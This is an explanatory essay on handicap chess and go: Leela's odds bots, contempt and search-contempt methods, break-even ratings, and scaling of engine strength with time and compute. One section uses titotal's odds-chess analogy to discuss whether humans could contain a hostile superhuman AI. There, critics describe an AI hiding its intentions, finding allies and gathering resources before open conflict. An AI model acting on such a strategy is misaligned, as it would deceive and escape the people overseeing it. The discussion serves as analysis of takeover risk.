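The first time limit was 3+0, with a few similar ones also allowed. After 300 games Leela had scored over 86%, so Kaufman raised the limit to 3+1, and titled players then played more than 400 games at that speed. Only Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a FIDE blitz rating above 2700, had a winning score, finishing 20–14 after a losing first day. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) lists International Master Felix Xie as the runner-up with 25–32, and nobody else scored much above 30%. Beating Leela took more than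 70 moves on average, so the extra second per move helped the human players a great deal.

A prize for the first success can go to a lucky player if enough people try. Someone who wins 40% of games has about a 10% chance of finishing ahead over 30 games, so ten such attempts would produce a winner nearly two times in three. But the best of the other challengers won only about 30%, and at that rate the chance is below 1% per attempt. Xiong was therefore probably as good as the bot at this handicap or slightly better. His 59% score corresponds to a lead of about 60 rating points, with a standard error of about the same size.

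Kaufman calculated the bot's performance rating at 3+1 as 2614 using its opponents' FIDE classical ratings and 2582 using their FIDE blitz ratings. A queen for a knight is therefore roughly a break-even handicap for an ordinary grandmaster at this speed. Xiong said that earlier practice against the full queen-odds bot had helped him, so a grandmaster without such practice would probably do worse.

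A second challenge, with Leela giving two knights at 3+0, opened on 21 March 2026. This time the prize was for the first player with at least ten wins and a winning score over all their games, so a failed attempt counted against the player. Kaufman expected that winning the prize would again take someone who had been rated above 2700.

### Kaufman's break-even ratings and piece values

After Jerusalem, Kaufman estimated the FIDE rating at which a person would score 50% against Leela. The 90+30 column below shows his figures for ordinary chess. He adds about 100 points for games at 45+30, and another 100 for Fischer Random chess, in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order and memorised openings are useless.

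| Handicap | 90+30 | 45+30 | Fischer Random, 90+30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | 2400 | 2500 | 2500 |
| Knight | 2600 | 2700 | 2700 |

The rook figure is well supported. It lies between Leela's performance against the titled players in Jerusalem and its performance against the whole field with a moderate amount added for juniors. Twelve of the 17 people who played at rook odds were aged 12 to 23, and young players' ratings tend to lag behind their strength as they improve.

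There are only ten classical games at knight odds, eight against Benjamin and two in Jerusalem. Leela's performance against Benjamin was about 2430, well below 2600. Leela has improved since then, and Kaufman describes a change to its search in February 2025 as a major gain in strength, so 2600 may well be right. He says that a win over the top-rated player in Jerusalem, an International Master rated 2463, confirms it. But Leela should score about 69% against that player if its true rating is 2600 and about 45% if it is 2430, so one win is only weak evidence for the higher rating.

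Kaufman also estimates how large each handicap is, counting the removal of the f-pawn as 1.

| Piece removed | Kaufman's handicap value | Textbook value |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 | 3 |
| Bishop | 3.5 | 3 |
| Rook | 4, perhaps slightly more | 5 |
| Queen | 8 | 9 |

He argues that the textbook values apply to endgames. At the start of the game a rook stands in the corner behind its own pawns, so its absence doesn't matter for many moves. On this scale a queen for a knight comes to 5 and two knights to 6, which agrees with Kaufman's view that the second challenge was slightly harder for Leela than the first.

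In the break-even table, the difference between a knight and a rook is one unit on this scale, or 200 rating points. Other results differ. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) values a rook at 4.6 and a knight at 3, with each unit worth about 70 rating points, so the difference is about 110 points. Nakamura's two blitz matches suggest about 150 after a correction for his games with White. The top-50 players as a group scored 4% at knight odds and 25% at rook odds, which suggests about 350. That figure is probably too high, because the Elo formula is least reliable at scores near zero.

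If the 200 points per unit also held for smaller handicaps, the break-even handicap for a player rated 2800 would be two pawns in classical chess. Nobody has tested this. In 2008 Milov, rated 2705, did slightly better than break even with handicaps that Kaufman valued at about a pawn and a half. At 200 points per unit, the break-even handicap for a player of that rating would now be about two and a half pawns.

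### Weaknesses of the evidence

Nearly all of the million online games were fast. Whittington, who has written chess programs since 1980, objects in *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026) that bullet and blitz prove nothing because people overlook things at those speeds. He wants games of 30 minutes or an hour. Kaufman replies that titled players seldom agree to long games for small prizes, that unknown amateurs are more likely to cheat for money, and that cheating is harder to detect in a long game. He adds that a strong grandmaster at 3+1 plays about as well as a typical 2200 player at 30+10.

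If he is right, blitz results still validly measure Leela's performance against a weaker kind of opponent, but we can't use them to determine what a grandmaster would score with two hours to think. Leela's performance rating in rook-odds games was about 600 points lower at classical speed than at blitz.

Cheating would make Leela look weaker than it is, since a person with secret help from an engine should win easily with an extra piece. Careless play by the human makes Leela look stronger. Nakamura talked to his viewers during the knight-odds games, had not prepared any openings and had meant to play only three games. Navara prepared for his match and won it. He also cared about more than the fee, since he turned down a longer match for twice the money, according to Kaufman's *Navara vs Leela Knight Odds Match* (2024).

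The players' identities are not always clear. Before the Liang match, Kaufman wrote that an anonymous grandmaster from Israel had scored 4½–5½ at 20+5. Blass looked up the games and found that one of the losses was at blitz and that the others were played at 15+5, with a score of 4½–4½. Kaufman accepted the correction and asked whether anyone could guess who the player was.

Kaufman is in the unusual position of estimating the break-even ratings for bots he also works on. In *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, he says that he writes their opening book, tunes their settings, tests new versions and runs the programs at home. He also puts up prizes and reports the results. His adjustments tend to favour Leela, as when he allows for underrated juniors or leaves out games lost because a computer restarted. Each adjustment is reasonable, but an independent analyst might have made smaller ones.

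However, the games are public, and Blass's correction shows that people do check them. Kaufman has also erred by underestimating his own program. In May 2025 he wrote that rook odds would be the appropriate handicap for Nakamura at 3+2, but Nakamura scored 32% when they played, so the estimate was about 130 points too low.

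## Does a handicap match measure strength or skill at playing from behind?

A handicap match measures both strength and skill at playing from behind, and one can change without the other. Between early 2024 and spring 2025, the rating a person needed to break even with Leela at queen odds rose by several hundred points, mostly because of changes that don't help an engine in an even game.

### Why strong engines play lost positions badly

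An engine normally looks for the move that gives it the best position against perfect replies. When it starts without its queen, every move loses to perfect replies, so it rates them all nearly the same. It may then trade pieces because trading looks no worse than its other moves. This greatly hurts its chances against a person, because each trade leaves the person fewer opportunities to make a mistake.

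*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains the alternative with rock-paper-scissors. Nobody can exploit a player who picks each option at random with equal probability, but that player gains nothing against someone who always throws rock. Throwing paper every time beats the rock player but risks losing every game to an opponent who notices and switches to scissors.

An engine that gives odds has to take a similar risk. For example, Leela will retreat a knight to avoid an exchange, even though this worsens its position. It also plays for pawn structures that people have rarely seen. An equally strong opponent would punish such moves, but people often don't.

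Playing from behind also means making the win hard to finish. In the queen-for-knight games, according to Leela Chess Zero, the bot often aimed for closed positions in which its opponent could make progress only by giving material back. A forum member with about 1,400 games against the queen-odds bot, and a win rate of about 20%, tells Kaufman that stalemate tricks still work in completely won endgames. (Stalemate is a draw that occurs when the player to move is not in check but has no legal move.)

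### Contempt

Leela's neural network estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss in each position, assuming that two equal players continue the game. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) introduced a setting that adjusts these chances for a difference in rating. Sadler, in *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler*, compares it to telling the engine that its opponent is 400 points weaker and asking for the best winning chances.

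Suppose one move leads to a simple endgame with a 4% chance of a draw and no chance of a win, and another leads to a messy middlegame with a 2% chance of a win and no chance of a draw. Against an equal opponent, both moves have an expected score of 0.02. A weaker opponent will make more mistakes in the middlegame, so with contempt on, the engine chooses that move.

The developers first suggested a difference of 250 points for knight odds and were using 450 by early 2024. The real gap between Leela and its opponents was much larger, but at a very high setting the engine evaluates almost every position as winning and again has little basis for choosing between moves.

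Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* estimates that, with contempt alone, Leela performed at about 2630 on the FIDE scale in rapid games at knight odds and at about 1800 on the Lichess scale at queen odds. Contempt changed how the engine evaluated positions but not the network's initial choice of moves to examine, so the engine had to search at least 10,000 positions per move before the setting had its full effect.

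The network had also learned from games that started with all the pieces. It played reasonably well without a rook and a knight, but badly without a bishop. Leela Chess Zero reports that the network behaved as if the missing bishop were still there and neglected the pawn weaknesses that resulted. The size of the handicap can't explain this, because a bishop is worth less than a rook and a knight together. The starting position was probably just too unlike anything in the training games.

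### Networks trained a piece down

The remedy was to train networks on odds games. Kolby Mcgowan, one of the developers, describes the method in the thread started by Kaufman. A Leela network plays a piece down against a network that imitates people, and the two never switch colours. The developers then train a network on 100,000 to 500,000 of these games. It learns odds play for one side and human play for the other, so its search can look for moves that people are likely to miss. The developers start from an existing strong network because training from scratch would take millions of games.

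The best measure of the gain is Leela's improvement of about 430 rating points between the Navara match, when it used only a contempt setting, and the Liang match, when it used a specialised network. Nine months of other tuning also contributed to the improvement.

The blitz challenges of 2026 also suggest that training matters. The Leela Chess Zero project reports almost as good results with two-knight odds as with queen-for-knight odds, although two knights are a slightly larger handicap. The two-knights bot used a network trained for its handicap, while the queen-for-knight bot used one trained for rook odds.

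The result also depends on which colour the bot plays. In March and April 2025 the queen-odds bot broke even at 3+2 with people rated 2767 on Lichess when it played White, and with people rated 2607 when it played Black. Kaufman (2025) notes in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* that the network had trained only as White. The developers estimate that playing White is worth about 100 points in odds chess, so some of the 160-point difference would exist even if the network had trained as both colours.

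### Search contempt

Leela chooses a move by building a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. On each pass, it favors the moves that have worked best so far but also gives some weight to moves it has examined little. The longer it searches, the larger the share of its passes that go to the opponent's best replies.

Searching too many positions hurts an engine that gives odds, because the engine finds the refutation of every trap and so stops setting traps. The developers therefore capped the search at about 800 positions per move for queen odds, 10,000 for rook odds and 20,000 for knight odds.

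Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, removes the need for the cap by changing how the search treats the opponent's moves. The search proceeds normally until it has visited a position with the opponent to move N times. It then freezes the proportions in which it has tried the replies, and from that point on it picks reply a at random with probability

P(a) = n_a/N,

where n_a is the number of the first N visits that went to a. The search of Leela's own moves continues to improve as before.

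For queen odds in April 2025, Kaufman gives a limit of N = 40. Suppose that 24 of the first 40 visits went to a natural reply after which Leela wins half the time, 12 to a reply after which it wins 30% of the time, and 4 to a refutation after which it always loses. If the visits are frozen in these proportions, the position is worth 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0, or 39%. An ordinary search would gradually shift its visits to the refutation, and the value would fall towards zero. Kaufman thinks the low limit also explains why the bot sometimes blunders in a single move, since its search has to treat the opponent as rather weak.

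Joshi compared the two kinds of search in queen-odds games against a fixed opponent.

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

The middle column is the clearest evidence that greater strength in even games doesn't always mean better odds play. Raising the number of positions from 800 to 20,000 makes an ordinary engine much stronger in even games, but here it lowered the win rate by ten percentage points. An even match and a queen-odds match would rank these two settings in opposite orders.

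If the win rates are treated as scores, search contempt gained about 160 rating points with 800 positions searched, and about 365 when each method searched the number of positions that suited it best. Against people online, it gained about 150 points. The gain against people is more relevant, because the search assumes its opponent will make certain mistakes, and a program may make them more reliably than people do.

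One of Joshi's examples shows how search contempt can choose a bad move against a strong opponent. In a level position, ordinary search chose a rook move that kept the game level. Search contempt, with N set to 5, chose a pawn move that led to a position worth −0.82 on a scale where −1 is a certain loss. The network initially evaluated that position as equal, and five visits were too few to correct the error.

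### Later changes and the total gain

The developers have since reduced this problem. According to Mcgowan, part of each search now looks for the opponent's best replies in the ordinary way, which prevents most blunders, while the rest samples from the frozen proportions. At Kaufman's suggestion, they also made the limit on total search variable. Deep search hurts Leela's play only while it is losing. Once the opponent has given back the extra material, Leela benefits again from looking for the best move against perfect replies.

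Kaufman gives no figures for how much strength Leela gained from the variable limit or from his opening book, a collection of prepared first moves for each handicap. Nobody seems to have compared results against people with the contempt setting on and off. There are at least rough estimates for the other changes.

| Change | Introduced | Approximate gain in rating points | Measured against |
|---|---|---|---|
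| Odds network | Autumn 2024 | 430 (standard error 170) | Two grandmasters at knight odds, 3+2 |
| Search contempt | February 2025 | 150 | People online |
| Larger queen-odds network | December 2025 | 50 | Other programs |

Only the larger network is also likely to help in even games, and it gives the smallest gain. Against an equal opponent, an engine would use an ordinary network, with contempt set to zero and N to infinity, which restores the ordinary search.

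At queen odds, Leela's performance rose from about 1800 in rapid games in early 2024 to about 2690 at 3+2 in spring 2025, averaged over both colours. Part of that increase comes from the faster time limit. In early 2024 the knight-odds bot performed about 200 points better in blitz than in rapid, and subtracting a similar amount here leaves a gain of nearly 700 points. This figure is rough because Lichess rates blitz and rapid separately, but *LeelaPieceOdds upgraded* (Kaufman, 2025) describes a similar improvement. The developers once expected players rated around 2400 on Lichess to be a fair match for the bot at knight odds, but by July 2025 it was beating them easily at odds of two knights.

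In the formula for a handicap game, the expected score depends on d − v, where d is the rating gap in even games and v is the value of the handicap. A queen's v varies between engines, so the formula works less well. For Leela, it was several hundred points lower in 2025 than in 2024, although d was almost unchanged.

Break-even handicaps can therefore rank two engines only if both have had similar preparation for odds games. Rybka in 2008 and Leela today differ in this preparation, so some of the apparent progress from one and a half pawns to two and a half is progress in playing from behind. A measured break-even handicap is also only a lower bound on the handicap the same engine could give after better preparation.

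Odds results are still meaningful. Leela beats strong players from positions that engines used to lose to them, and knowing where people go wrong is part of being better than people at chess. But that ability is different from the one that decides a match between two engines.

### Winning chances and points in go

Go programs have a similar problem, both when they are ahead and when they are behind. AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning regardless of the margin, so it would choose a move that won by half a point with a probability of 99.1% over one that won by 20 points with a probability of 99.0%. *SAI* (2019), a paper on a program for the 9 by 9 board, notes that AlphaGo was known to play suboptimal endgame moves for this reason. When such a program is far behind, every move has a winning chance near zero, so the differences between moves are mostly noise, and the program may play wild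 moves that lose even more points.

KataGo's developers addressed this by training its network to predict the final score and which side will own each point of the board, as well as the result, as described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go (2019)*. The program then maximises the sum of a term for winning and a term for the score, as its developer explains in *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*. If two moves both leave a 1% chance of winning, but one is expected to lose by 17 points and the other by 20, the score term favours the first.

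Small gains like this are often enough to win a handicap game. Against Shin, KataGo had to recover about 18.5 points over roughly 110 to 145 of its own moves, or about a seventh of a point per move. It didn't need to trick him if he kept making small errors.

The score can't be the only goal, however, because a program that maximized only the score would choose a safe 2-point loss over a risky attempt to win. In *KataGo new run*, the developer, lightvector (2020), calls the program "partly but not completely score maximizing". KataGo's handicap training also makes it somewhat more willing to take risks. In some of its practice games, one copy searches up to eight times as much as the other, and both copies receive this information. The stronger copy learns to prefer positions where a shallow search goes wrong, and the weaker one learns to keep the position simple.

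The Leela developers did something similar, but their odds networks practise against imitations of people, while KataGo practises against weakened copies of itself. KataGo has had little chance to learn which mistakes people typically make, so a go program trained the way Leela was could probably give Shin a larger handicap than KataGo can.

### An amateur against Stockfish

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared humanity facing a superhuman AI to an amateur playing chess against a grandmaster. The amateur should expect to lose, without being able to say how. In 2023 the blogger titotal replied in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* that in odds chess, an amateur with enough extra material can beat a grandmaster or even the best engine.

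titotal had a Lichess rapid rating of 1600, which an online calculator converted to about 1100 on the FIDE scale. The opponent was Stockfish 14, one of the strongest engines, at the highest level Lichess offers. In an even game titotal's nominal chance of winning was one in 1.3 million.

| Stockfish plays without | titotal's results |
|---|---|
| Queen | Lost 1 game out of 10 |
| Two bishops | Won 2 out of 4 |
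| One rook | About 20 losses before the first draw, then about 30 more games before the first win |
| One knight | Lost every game |

titotal's method at queen odds was to avoid large blunders and trade pieces whenever possible. By the textbook values, the player starts with 39 points of material against 30, an advantage of 30%. After all the knights and bishops have come off, it is 27 against 18, or 50%, and the engine has fewer pieces left to set traps with.

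From this, titotal concluded that some imbalance of resources will always be too large for intelligence to overcome. People might have such an advantage if they discovered a hostile AI early, because they would have the world's armies and the AI would still depend on them for electricity and servers. A less intelligent AI under human control might also defeat a more intelligent, uncontrolled one.

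Readers objected that Stockfish was the wrong engine for the test. It plays as if its opponent were as strong as itself, so it doesn't set traps that a strong player would see through, and it wasn't designed to start without a queen. Some suggested that an engine trained to exploit human mistakes would do far better, and Leela's odds bots soon did.

titotal's results at queen odds put Stockfish at about 1220 on the Lichess rapid scale, while Leela performed at about 1800 with contempt alone. By December 2024, the Leela Chess Zero project put its queen-odds bot between 2000 and 2700, depending on the time limit. Even if the bot were rated 2000, a player rated 1600 would be expected to score only 9% against it, whereas titotal scored about 90% against Stockfish.

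That comparison is probably somewhat unfair to people. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of the bot's games on Lichess, suggests that the statistics are biased in Leela's favour because people who start winning tend to stop or choose a smaller advantage, and many copy the bot's fast play. Thinking time also matters a great deal. Kaufman, a grandmaster in his late seventies, says he generally loses to the queen-odds bot at blitz and generally beats it at rapid.

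titotal's broader claim has held up better than the numbers. A commenter on the same analysis, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess in total, beat Leela on the tenth attempt or sooner when it started without both bishops and both knights. Once trades had left Leela with little more than a rook, it had so few moves that the commenter could check each one for danger. So there is still a handicap at which a near-beginner wins, though it is now much larger than titotal's games suggested.

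The more serious objection is that handicap chess is a poor model of an AI starting with fewer resources in the world. In chess, the side with less material can't hide its intentions, find allies, acquire new pieces or postpone the game. A capable AI could try all of these, and would have good reason to avoid open conflict until it had at least as many resources as its opponents. Critics add that intelligence matters more in games with more possible moves. It gives no advantage in noughts and crosses once both players know how to draw, and the world allows far more options than chess.

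titotal's essay had already granted much of this. It says that secret information, new technology and betrayal would all favour the more intelligent side, and that a grandmaster might do better than Stockfish at odds by choosing traps to suit the opponent. titotal's answer is that the imbalance of resources could also be far greater than a queen, and that it is hard to outthink a missile on its way to a server farm. Both points are reasonable, but neither gives any idea of where the break-even point would lie. titotal says that people would need far more than a 30% advantage in numbers, and Leela's progress since then is a reason to put the requirement higher still.

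## How much strength does extra thinking time or computing power buy?

Doubling a chess engine's thinking time adds 60 to 130 rating points in very fast games and about 40 to 70 in longer ones. A strong human player gains roughly 110 points per doubling between blitz and classical games. But modern engines are so far ahead that they can probably match the best human with a few hundredths of a second per move.

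Time odds avoid the main difficulty with piece odds, because both sides start from the ordinary position and the engine needs no special skill at playing from behind. Time odds also carry over easily to other games, and even to non-game tasks such as research.

### Seconds, positions and hardware

A tester can limit an engine's time, the number of positions it searches per move, or the hardware it runs on. Time is the simplest limit, but it makes the result depend on the machine. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, limits the number of positions instead. The program then finishes sooner on a faster computer rather than searching more, and other work on the same machine doesn't change its strength.

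Position counts are hard to compare between programs. Stockfish searches about a million positions a second on one processor core. Leela runs a large neural network on each position, and its kind of search is about a thousand times slower, according to *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* (Meloni, 2021). Even two versions of one engine use positions differently. *Useful data*, a collection of test results from Stockfish's developers, shows that Stockfish 9 had to search 31 times as many positions to look 30 half-moves ahead instead of 20, while Stockfish 17 needs only ten times as many.

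Hardware is the least precise way to limit an engine. In one-minute games, Stockfish gained 179 points from using eight processor threads instead of one, but 218 from eight times as much thinking time. Setting an engine to report its five best moves instead of one also lowers its strength by about 235 points at that speed, because it spends time on moves it won't play.

### The break-even time ratio

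Testers express one engine's superiority as a ratio of thinking times by increasing the weaker engine's time until the scores are level. Stockfish's developers did this with version 17 and the older version 14, playing nearly 72,000 games at each setting. Stockfish 17 had either 10 seconds for the whole game plus a tenth of a second per move, or six times as much.

| Stockfish 14's time relative to Stockfish 17's | Stockfish 17's lead, 10-second games | Stockfish 17's lead, 60-second games |
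|---|---|---|
| Equal | 165 | 164 |
| 4 times | 42 | 88 |
| 6 times | 7 | 63 |
| 8 times | −18 | 46 |

In the shorter games, Stockfish 17 loses its lead when Stockfish 14 has about six and a half times as much time. In the longer games, Stockfish 17 was still ahead when Stockfish 14 had eight times as much, and extending the trend gives the developers' figure of 16. The lead at equal time is the same in both, but the ratio is higher in the longer games because extra time adds less strength there. Giving Stockfish 14 eight times as much time cut Stockfish 17's lead by 183 points in the shorter games and by 118 in the longer ones.

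These games began from openings that favour one side, and the engines played each opening twice, swapping colours. Balanced openings produce more draws, and they cut Stockfish 17's equal-time lead in the longer games from 164 points to 72. The break-even ratio changed much less. It was about 5 in the shorter games and still close to 16 in the longer ones. A time ratio is therefore a more stable measure of the gap between two engines than a rating difference, if one also states how much time the stronger engine had.

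The time ratio needed for an even match can become very large when engines are further apart in strength. In *The 100:1 Time Odds Massacre*, a forum post from 2026, Stockfish 18 with 9 seconds for the game beat Houdini 6, a leading engine of the 2010s, with 15 minutes. The score of 65.5–34.5 puts Stockfish about 110 Elo points ahead despite the 100:1 odds. If each further doubling of time is worth 50 points to Houdini, it would need four or five times its 15 minutes to break even.

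### Points per doubling

How much strength an engine gains from doubling its thinking time depends on how long it already thinks. Laskos, in *Elo points gain from doubling time*, measured this for Komodo 5 by playing it at four speeds against another engine in about 12,000 games. The other figures below come from the Stockfish developers' tests, in which the older Stockfish played copies of itself and Stockfish 14 played Stockfish 17.

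| Engine | Increase in time | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Komodo 5 | 0.5 to 1 second a move | 107 |
| Komodo 5 | 1 to 2 seconds a move | 93 |
| Komodo 5 | 2 to 4 seconds a move | 81 |
| Older Stockfish | 10 to 80 seconds a game | 131 |
| Older Stockfish | 60 to 480 seconds a game | 73 |
| Stockfish 14 | 10 to 80 seconds a game | 61 |
| Stockfish 14 | 60 to 480 seconds a game | 39 |

An engine searches many possible continuations, so each extra turn of lookahead multiplies the work. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, give the example of a game with ten possible moves per turn. Looking four turns ahead takes 10,000 evaluations, and looking six turns ahead takes a million. Doubling the time therefore adds only a small, roughly constant amount of lookahead. The further ahead an engine already searches, the less often one more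 turn of lookahead changes its choice of move.

Laskos's rule of thumb for Houdini 3, in *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, is that doubling the number of positions searched per move, N, adds about 18,100/(ln N)² Elo points, or 95 points at a million positions and 42 at a billion. Another contributor to *Elo points gain from doubling time* proposes 100·t^(−0.15) points for an engine that thinks for t seconds per move, which gives 46 points at three minutes a move. *400,000 Nodes Per Move Scaling* (Cscuile, 2018) found much smaller gains for Leela at the time, with a doubling beyond 400,000 positions per move adding only 1 to 7 points.

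Draws explain part of the decline. Blass, in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, says that a doubling used to be worth about 70 points but gains today's top engines almost nothing, and guesses that the gain would be larger in a version of chess without draws. For the matches between Stockfish 17 and 14, the developers also calculate a rating difference that counts only the pairs of games that one side won overall. On that scale, a doubling was worth 67 points in the shorter games and 57 in the longer ones, a drop less than half as large as the one from 61 to 39.

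Because the value of a doubling changes, a fixed conversion from points to speed can be badly wrong. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, convert Stockfish's rating gains into an equivalent speed-up with the formula

speed-up factor = exp(gap/143),

which makes a doubling worth 143 × ln 2, or 99 points. They estimate that Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year between 2013 and 2024. The constant matches the developers' results for small speed-ups, where 1% more speed gained 1.43 points in one-minute games. But it doesn't hold for large ones. It predicts a gain of 297 points from eight times as much time, and the developers measured 218. It also turns the 164-point gap between Stockfish 17 and 14 into a factor of 3.1, while the time-odds matches point to about 16. The 55% is therefore probably too low, at least for recent years.

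### From no search to 100,000 positions

The tests so far begin with engines that already search deeply, while Braun's study covers almost the whole range of search budgets. The program learned chess from 3.25 million games against itself, in two and a half days on eight graphics cards that cost $43 to rent. Braun then played it in 100-game matches against Stockfish 13, which also had fixed limits on how many positions it could search. At each budget, the program played two Stockfish opponents, and its rating comes from the match with the closer score.

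| Positions searched per move | Rating | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

Over the last tenfold increase in positions searched, the program gained 41 points per doubling, close to the figure for Stockfish 14 in its longer games. The 41-point figure may slightly understate the value of search, because the program examined 16 positions at a time in its largest searches, which is faster but a little less effective. The ratings for small searches are less certain. At 100 positions, games against the second opponent implied a rating of 2,328 instead of 2,456, while at 100,000 the two estimates differ by 4 points.

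More search only partly made up for a weaker network. Braun also trained a network about 13 times smaller on stored positions from the program's games. It reached a rating of 2,873 when searching 100,000 positions per move, below the full network's rating at 1,000 positions per move.

### Computing power spent on training

Developers can also use computing power before play, to train the program. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) studied this with Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 programs of different sizes, on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, using AlphaZero, DeepMind's method of learning by self-play. Saved versions of these programs then played each other, with 1,024 games per pairing.

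On every board, the best programs followed the same curve. With very little training, they played no better than random. After that, they gained about 500 rating points for each tenfold increase in training compute until they reached perfect play. Jones could identify perfect play because an existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards of up to 9 by 9. Each extra row and column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. The results on small boards also predicted those on larger ones well.

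A gain of 500 points per tenfold is 150 per doubling, so a program with twice the training compute should win about 70% of its games. Jones puts it at roughly two-thirds and points out that a very simple game gives the same result. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with compute C_A then beats one with C_B with probability

C_A/(C_A + C_B).

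This is the Bradley–Terry formula with compute in place of strength. Perhaps each program has a pool of strategies proportional in size to its compute, and the program that finds the better strategy wins, but Jones says the agreement may be a coincidence.

Training and search could replace each other. On the 9 by 9 board, a program with ten times the training needed only about a fifteenth of the search to play equally well, until its search was down to a single position. Fifteen times the search was therefore worth about 500 points too, or 128 per doubling. Jones had expected the same gain in strength to take much less computing through search than through training. Jones's explanation is that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

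Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, repeated the experiment with Connect Four and Pentago, a five-in-a-row game in which players rotate parts of the board. They write strength S, in the Bradley–Terry sense, as proportional to C^α, where C is training compute. The exponent α was 0.55 in both games, which multiplied by 400 gives a gain of 220 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute. When training compute was plentiful, strength grew with the size of the network instead, with exponents of 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago. As in Hex, the gains continued until the programs came close to perfect play.

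Jones's results correspond to an exponent of about 1.3, more than twice as high. Neumann and Gros don't know why, though the games differ and Jones varied the number of layers in the network as well as their width. An exponent measured in one game may not hold in another.

Thompson and colleagues studied much longer periods, using 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and 104 results for go programs since 1990. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points in chess and 246 in go. The chess figure is close to the 200 points IBM's engineers expected when planning Deep Blue.

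| Game | What increased | Points per tenfold | Expected score with twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex (Jones) | Training | 500 | 70% |
| Connect Four and Pentago (Neumann and Gros) | Training | 220 | 59% |
| Chess, 1957–2019 (Thompson and colleagues) | Computing power during play | 242 | 60% |
| Go, since 1990 (Thompson and colleagues) | Computing power during play | 246 | 60% |
| Chess (Braun) | Search, 10,000 to 100,000 positions | 137 | 56% |

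In chess, computing power accounts for 88% of the variation in strength, and Thompson and colleagues attribute the other 12% to factors such as better algorithms. That probably understates the effect of algorithms. Computers became faster while programmers were writing better programs, so a comparison across decades can't cleanly separate the two effects, and the 242 points may include some of the gains from better algorithms. In go, computing power accounts for only 49% of the variation.

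### What time is worth to people

Chess players usually put the difference between blitz and classical play at about 500 rating points. In a 60-move game, a time limit of 3+2 gives each player five minutes, and 90+30 gives two hours. That is 24 times as long, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling is worth about 110 points. Engines gain a similar amount per doubling when they have about a second per move.

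Kaufman, writing for Leela Chess Zero, concludes from the 600-point gap at rook odds that odds games widen the difference between fast and slow play. But the players in Jerusalem were much weaker than the grandmasters Leela met at blitz. If only the titled players in Jerusalem are counted, the gap is 492 points, almost exactly the usual estimate. The 600-point figure also has a standard error of about 75, so chance could account for any remaining excess.

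The gain per extra minute falls quickly. If going from blitz to 90+30 adds 500 points, and the step from 45+30 to 90+30 accounts for 100 of them, as Kaufman's break-even ratings imply, then the first 70 extra minutes add nearly 6 points a minute and the next 45 add about 2.

Nobody seems to have measured the gain beyond classical time limits as carefully. Correspondence games allow days per move, but today's correspondence players generally use engines. If a person kept gaining 110 points each time their thinking time doubled, they would need about 300 hours per game to gain 800 points. That estimate is probably optimistic, because people get tired and forget lines they have already worked out. Much of a grandmaster's skill also lies in recognising good moves quickly, which extra hours don't improve much.

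### Can time odds alone make an even game?

If extra time can't bring people up to an engine's level, testers can cut the engine's time instead. To estimate how large a cut is needed, Meloni linked Stockfish 13 to a rating scale based on games between computers and people. Meloni made the link through Fruit 2.2.1, an older engine rated 2830 on that scale, about the level of the best human players, by playing more than 110,000 games among Fruit and versions of Stockfish with different limits.

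Stockfish needed fewer than 100,000 positions a move to beat Fruit. Braun, whose own ratings are based on this work, read Stockfish's ratings from Meloni's graph as 2700 at 20,000 positions a move and 2960 at 50,000. A rating of 2830 therefore corresponds to about 32,000 positions, which takes one modern processor core three hundredths of a second. A person in a classical game has about two minutes a move, so a person rated 2830 would need nearly 4,000 times as much thinking time as Stockfish to break even.

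At blitz, the ratio of human to engine thinking time would be smaller, about 700 to 1. A player who drops from 2830 to 2330 should break even with Stockfish when the player has five seconds and the engine searches about 7,000 positions, which takes it seven thousandths of a second. The ratio falls because an engine this restricted loses about 250 points each time its budget halves, while a person loses about 110.

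Estimates based on old hardware support the same conclusion. Thompson and colleagues cite a study that found a modern chess program would have played at Garry Kasparov's level on a 1994 desktop computer. Deep Blue needed a supercomputer that searched 200 million positions a second to beat him.

A contributor to *Stockfish Handicap Matches* finds it hard to believe, though not impossible, that Stockfish could hold its own against grandmasters with about four thousandths of a second a move on a modern computer, which the contributor equates to blitz on a 66 MHz machine. By Meloni's scale it might, because four thousand positions correspond to a rating of about 2140, and a grandmaster rated 2600 plays at around 2100 in blitz if the usual 500-point gap is right.

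None of these figures comes from a match between a grandmaster and an engine limited in this way. They rely on a chain of games between engines, in which only the last link involves people. There is a little direct evidence at a lower level of play. A commenter on Meloni's page, rated around 1500, reports breaking even at about 1,000 positions, where Braun's reading of the graph gives 1,700.

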